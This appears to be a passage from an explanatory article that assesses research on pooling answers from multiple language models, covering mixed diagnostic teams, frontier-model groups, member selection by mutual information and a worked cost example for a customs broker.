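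A system called ModelSwitch gives further evidence for mixing models. *Do We Truly Need So Many Samples?* (Chen, Xun and colleagues, 2026) tested it with two older models, Gemini 1.5 Flash and GPT-4o mini, which scored 72.7% and 71.7% on a mathematics benchmark with one answer per question. Repeated sampling, with up to 16 answers per question, raised Gemini to 75.3% and GPT-4o mini to 72.7%. Splitting the 16 answers between the two models gave 79.7%, which is 4.4 points higher than repeated sampling from Gemini alone.

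In the train question, two models can correct each other even when both are usually wrong. Suppose one model gives the right answer, 6:35, in 40% of its runs, 7:35 in 45% and 8:35 in 15%. Another also answers 6:35 in 40%, but 8:35 in 45% and 7:35 in 15%. A vote over many runs of either model alone would return a wrong answer. With equal numbers of runs from both, 6:35 wins with 40% of the votes, because each wrong answer gets only 30%. If the second model's answers were distributed like the first's, the pooled vote would still return 7:35, with 45%.

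Li and colleagues also tested an evenly matched pair, with a less favourable result. Qwen2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B each scored about 66% on MMLU. Combining three answers from each scored 70.7%, compared with 69.0% for six from Qwen and 71.3% for six from Llama. But Qwen combined the answers in all three cases, so the test with six Llama answers also used two different models. In a further test, the researchers started by combining 30 answers from Qwen. Adding Llama raised accuracy by about 2%, while adding a model about 5% weaker than Qwen lowered it by more than 1.5%.

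Pooling equally accurate models doesn't guarantee a large gain, because the models may still make the same mistakes. In the study of Fermi estimates, pooling five different models of similar accuracy gave only 6.6% less error than pooling five runs of one model.

### Mixed teams on difficult diagnoses

Yuan and colleagues compared a mixed team of models with teams of identical models on medical cases. Three "doctor" models took turns proposing a ranked list of diagnoses, each reading the whole conversation so far. A supervisor model gave feedback, decided when to stop and wrote the final list. The mixed team had one copy each of o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and each of the other teams had three copies of one of these models.

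The researchers used about 500 cases of rare disease from a collection called RareBench and 165 difficult case reports from another, DiagnosisArena. The table gives the percentage of cases in which each system listed the right diagnosis:

| | RareBench, first on the list | RareBench, in the top ten | DiagnosisArena, first on the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best single model | 37.6 (Gemini) | 56.4 (Gemini) | 32.1 (o4-mini) |
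| Best team of identical models | 36.6 (Gemini) | 57.1 (Claude) | 35.8 (o4-mini) |
| Mixed team | 39.3 | 61.4 | 36.4 |

The mixed team came first in every column of the table, but its leads for the top diagnosis are small. On DiagnosisArena, it got one more case right than three copies of o4-mini. The RareBench cases came from three sets, and on the largest, Gemini alone scored slightly higher than the mixed team (36.2% to 35.7%). The table shows the mixed team 1.7 points ahead of Gemini on RareBench, but weighting the three sets by size reduces that lead to about 1.0 point.

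Mixing helped more with the top-ten lists, where the lead was more than four points. A list of ten has room for diagnoses from several members, so the team doesn't have to pick one. This could be more useful to a doctor who wants ideas to investigate than to a patient who needs one answer.

Yuan and colleagues conclude from DiagnosisArena that a mixed team can succeed even with weak members, since Gemini and Claude each scored only about 20% alone. But o4-mini, the strongest model on these cases, supervised every team. Under its supervision, three copies of Gemini scored 33.9% and three copies of Claude scored 32.7%, both close to the 32.1% that o4-mini scored alone. Those teams may have done well mainly because o4-mini wrote their final lists.

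The researchers also tried other supervisors on the smallest of the three RareBench sets, which has 40 cases. The mixed team beat the best team of identical models by two cases with o4-mini as supervisor, three with Gemini and six with Claude. This consistency is encouraging, but 40 cases are too few to measure the size of the advantage. The mixed team was not always the most expensive, since teams of three Geminis or three Claudes sometimes held longer conversations.

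### Frontier groups against their best member

Tian, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Strongest LLM*, tested a group of four models that were among the strongest available at the time. Each model could propose an answer or vote for an existing one, and a new answer restarted the voting. The model whose answer won then wrote the final response after reading the others' answers. These are the accuracies on graduate-level science (GPQA-Diamond), following detailed instructions (IFEval) and reasoning about stories (MuSR):

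| | GPQA-Diamond | IFEval | MuSR | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 85.9% | 66.0% | 69.6% | 73.8% |
| GPT-5 | 84.8% | 87.4% | 69.2% | 80.5% |
| Grok 4 | 85.4% | 84.7% | 67.6% | 79.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 68.2% | 63.6% | 62.8% | 64.9% |
| Group | 87.4% | 88.0% | 68.3% | 81.2% |

The group beat the best member on two tests and lost to it on the third, but all three differences could easily be due to chance. The 1.5-point lead on GPQA-Diamond, for example, is three questions out of 198. Tian and colleagues also didn't test a group made up of repeated answers from one model, so even a clear lead might have come from the extra computation rather than from combining different models.

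A group like this is most useful to someone who doesn't know which model is best for the task. Gemini had the highest score of any single model on two of the tests, but it scored 22 points lower than the group on IFEval. Still, GPT-5 alone averaged only 0.7 points less than the group across all the tests, with far less computation.

At least one member had the right answer on 95.5% of the GPQA-Diamond questions, but the group still got many of those questions wrong. One question asked how many of six stars a certain instrument could detect. Claude Sonnet 4, the weakest member, excluded a star bright enough to overload the detector and correctly answered two. The other three models answered three, which became the group's answer.

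Hiding who wrote each answer and how other models voted keeps the models' judgements more independent. When the models could see who had written each answer, GPT-5 voted for its own 88% of the time instead of 81%, and ties rose from 14% to 23% of questions. When they could see earlier votes, the answer that received the first vote won 68% of the time instead of 54%.

de Curtò and de Zarzà (2026), in *Collective Intelligence with Foundation Models*, make a stronger claim for mixing. In their system, solvers write solutions, a critic revises them and an aggregator writes the final one. The score for final solutions runs from 0 to 1:

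| System | Final solution | Individual steps |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B alone | 0.52 | 0.50 |
| One Llama solver, with Llama as critic and aggregator | 0.60 | 0.28 |
| Three Llama solvers, with Llama as critic and aggregator | 0.61 | 0.27 |
| Three different solvers, with a different critic and aggregator | 0.63 | 0.64 |

The paper concludes that model diversity is essential for sound reasoning, because the score for individual steps more than doubled in the system that mixed models. But that system also had a new critic (DeepSeek-R1), a new aggregator (GPT-OSS-120B) and a stronger solver, Hermes-4-405B, which beat Llama when each worked alone. The improvement could have come from any of these. A cleaner test would have kept the critic and aggregator fixed and compared the three different solvers with three copies of Hermes.

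The scoring is also a weak measure of correctness. Half of the score depends on how similar the response is to a reference solution, and the other half is the share of the reference's numbers that appear anywhere in the response. To score individual steps, a program looks for labels such as "Step 1:" and compares each step with the matching one in the reference. A correct solution with a different layout could score badly. This might explain why, compared with Llama alone, the all-Llama groups did better on final solutions but much worse on steps.

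### Do combinations always win?

In June 2026, Andrew Trask argued in *Today's Frontier AI companies will never exceed the AI capability frontier again* that networks of smaller models had overtaken every frontier system in speed, accuracy and cost, and that the companies behind those systems could not regain the lead. Two weeks earlier, OpenRouter, a company that sells access to many models, had released Fusion, which sends a question to several models and has a judge model combine their answers. The company's announcement, *Surpassing Frontier Performance with Model Fusion* (Thomas, 2026), reported that panels consistently beat individual models.

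The DeepLearning.AI newsletter *Zhipu's GLM-5.2 is the new top open model* reports scores on 100 research tasks. Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which both now have successors, scored 69% together, while Fable 5 alone scored 65.3%. A panel of three cheaper models came close to Fable 5 alone, scoring 64.7% at about half the cost.

Running Opus 4.8 twice and combining the answers raised its score by almost seven points, while combining Fable 5 with GPT-5.5 raised Fable 5's score by only 3.7. The reported scores don't include two combined answers from Fable 5, so they don't show whether adding GPT-5.5 helped more than a second run of Fable 5 would have. If that second run had added four points, Fable 5 alone would have beaten the mixed panel.

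"Always" is also too strong for the other results. Most of Chen's groups of three lost to their best member, Tian's group lost on MuSR, and the flagship medical council only tied with Gemini 3 Pro. A weaker, more defensible claim is that a group that includes the best model could always match it by returning that model's answer. To beat it, the group needs a way to identify when another answer is better.

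### Choosing the members

Turkmen and colleagues prove that the five most accurate models make the best group of five for true-or-false questions if the models err independently and the best possible rule combines their answers. When errors are correlated, a slightly weaker model that makes different mistakes can be more useful than a stronger one.

One measure of a group's usefulness is mutual information, the amount by which its members' answers reduce uncertainty about the right one. Before anyone answers a true-or-false question, the uncertainty is 1 bit if both answers are equally probable. A 90% accurate model removes 0.53 bits. Adding an exact copy of it removes nothing more, while adding a 70% accurate model with independent errors removes another 0.04. When these two models disagree, the 90% model is still more likely to be right, so more information doesn't always mean higher accuracy.

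Their method starts with the most informative model and repeatedly adds whichever one contributes the most new information. If the models' errors don't depend on whether a statement is true or false, the contribution of model *j* to an existing group *S* is

I(Y; Xⱼ) − I(Xⱼ; X_S) + I(Eⱼ; E_S),

where *I* is mutual information, *Y* is the right answer, *X* stands for the models' answers and *E* for their errors. The first term rewards accuracy, and the second penalises a model for repeating what the group already says. The last term rewards any predictable relation between the new model's errors and the group's. For example, if two models never err on the same question, then whenever they agree on a true-or-false question, they must both be right.

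On medical questions, this method chose GPT-5-chat, GPT-4.1, Qwen3-235B, Kimi K2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which together had an error rate of 16.3%, compared with 17.0% for the five most accurate models, at least four of which came from OpenAI. Without the last term of the formula, the method added Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-4.1-nano straight after GPT-5-chat. Both are only about 66% accurate, and the error rate levelled off at about 17.3%.

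However, GPT-5-chat alone had an error rate of about 16.9%, so the best choice of five models improved on it by only about 0.6 points, and pooling the five most accurate models gave no improvement. Results were similar on general-knowledge questions, where the error rate was 14.4% for four well-chosen models, 15.0% for the four most accurate and about 15.0% for the best model alone.

Using all 13 models on the general-knowledge questions raised the error rate to 17.1%. The combining rule had to learn from examples what each pattern of answers meant, and 13 true-or-false answers can form 8,192 patterns. The training set had only about 8,000 examples, so many patterns were rare or absent. A sophisticated combining rule can therefore do worse with more models unless it has many more training examples.

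ModelSwitch chooses which models to use separately for each question. It queries the strongest model several times and stops if all the answers match. If they differ, it moves to the next model. If no model is fully consistent, it takes a vote that gives more weight to consistent and generally stronger models. With two models and a budget of 16 answers, it used 34% fewer than the budget on average.

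In a plain vote between two models with eight answers each, skipping the second model when the first gives the same answer eight times does not reduce accuracy. The second could at best tie, and ModelSwitch settles ties in favour of the first. But if the first model gives the same wrong answer every time, the second is never consulted. Chen and colleagues found that consistent answers were much more often right than wrong for all six models they examined, but those models were older and smaller, and the errors that stronger models still make tend to be more consistent.

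### Deciding whether to pool

Suppose a customs broker uses language models to assign tariff codes to products. On 1,000 products with known codes, model A is right on 900, B on 880, C on 870 and D on 750. The broker can decide whether to pool the models by checking five conditions, starting with those that could rule out pooling with the least work.

Pooling is worthwhile only if other models could correct enough of model A's mistakes. A misses 100 products, and all three models miss 40 of those. Choosing among their answers could therefore add at most 60 right answers, or 6 percentage points. If all three had missed 95 of the 100, choosing among them could add at most 5 right answers, and the broker could stop here and use A.

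The members should also be similarly accurate. B and C are within three points of A, but D is 15 points behind. Even with independent errors, a true-or-false vote among A and two models as weak as D would only be as accurate as A alone, so the broker leaves D out.

Next, the broker checks whether the models make different errors. B and C are both right on 38 of the 100 products that A misses, and they agree on the same wrong code for 8 of the 900 that A gets right. If A's answer is used when all three differ, a majority vote fixes 38 mistakes and adds 8, which raises accuracy from 90% to 93%. The broker also runs A three times on each product and takes a vote among those answers, which reaches 90.8% accuracy, 2.2 points lower than mixing the models.

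The group also needs a way to recognise the right answer. Tariff codes are easy to count, but a vote finds the right one only if at least two models give it. For 22 of the products that A misses, only B or only C gives the right code. To recover those, the broker would need another check, such as comparing each proposed code with the official notes. If the models were writing reports, the broker couldn't count votes and would have to test whether a chair could pick out the best parts.

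Finally, the gain has to be worth the cost of the extra answers. Say the broker handles 10,000 products a month, each answer costs 2 cents and each wrong code costs €5 to correct. The broker can ask A and B first and call C only when they disagree, because two matching codes already make a majority. If A and B agree on 86% of products, the extra answers cost €228 a month. At the accuracy measured in the test, the vote would prevent about 300 errors and save €1,500 in corrections. If a wrong code cost only 50 cents to correct, the vote would save €150, less than the extra answers cost, and the broker would do better to use A alone.
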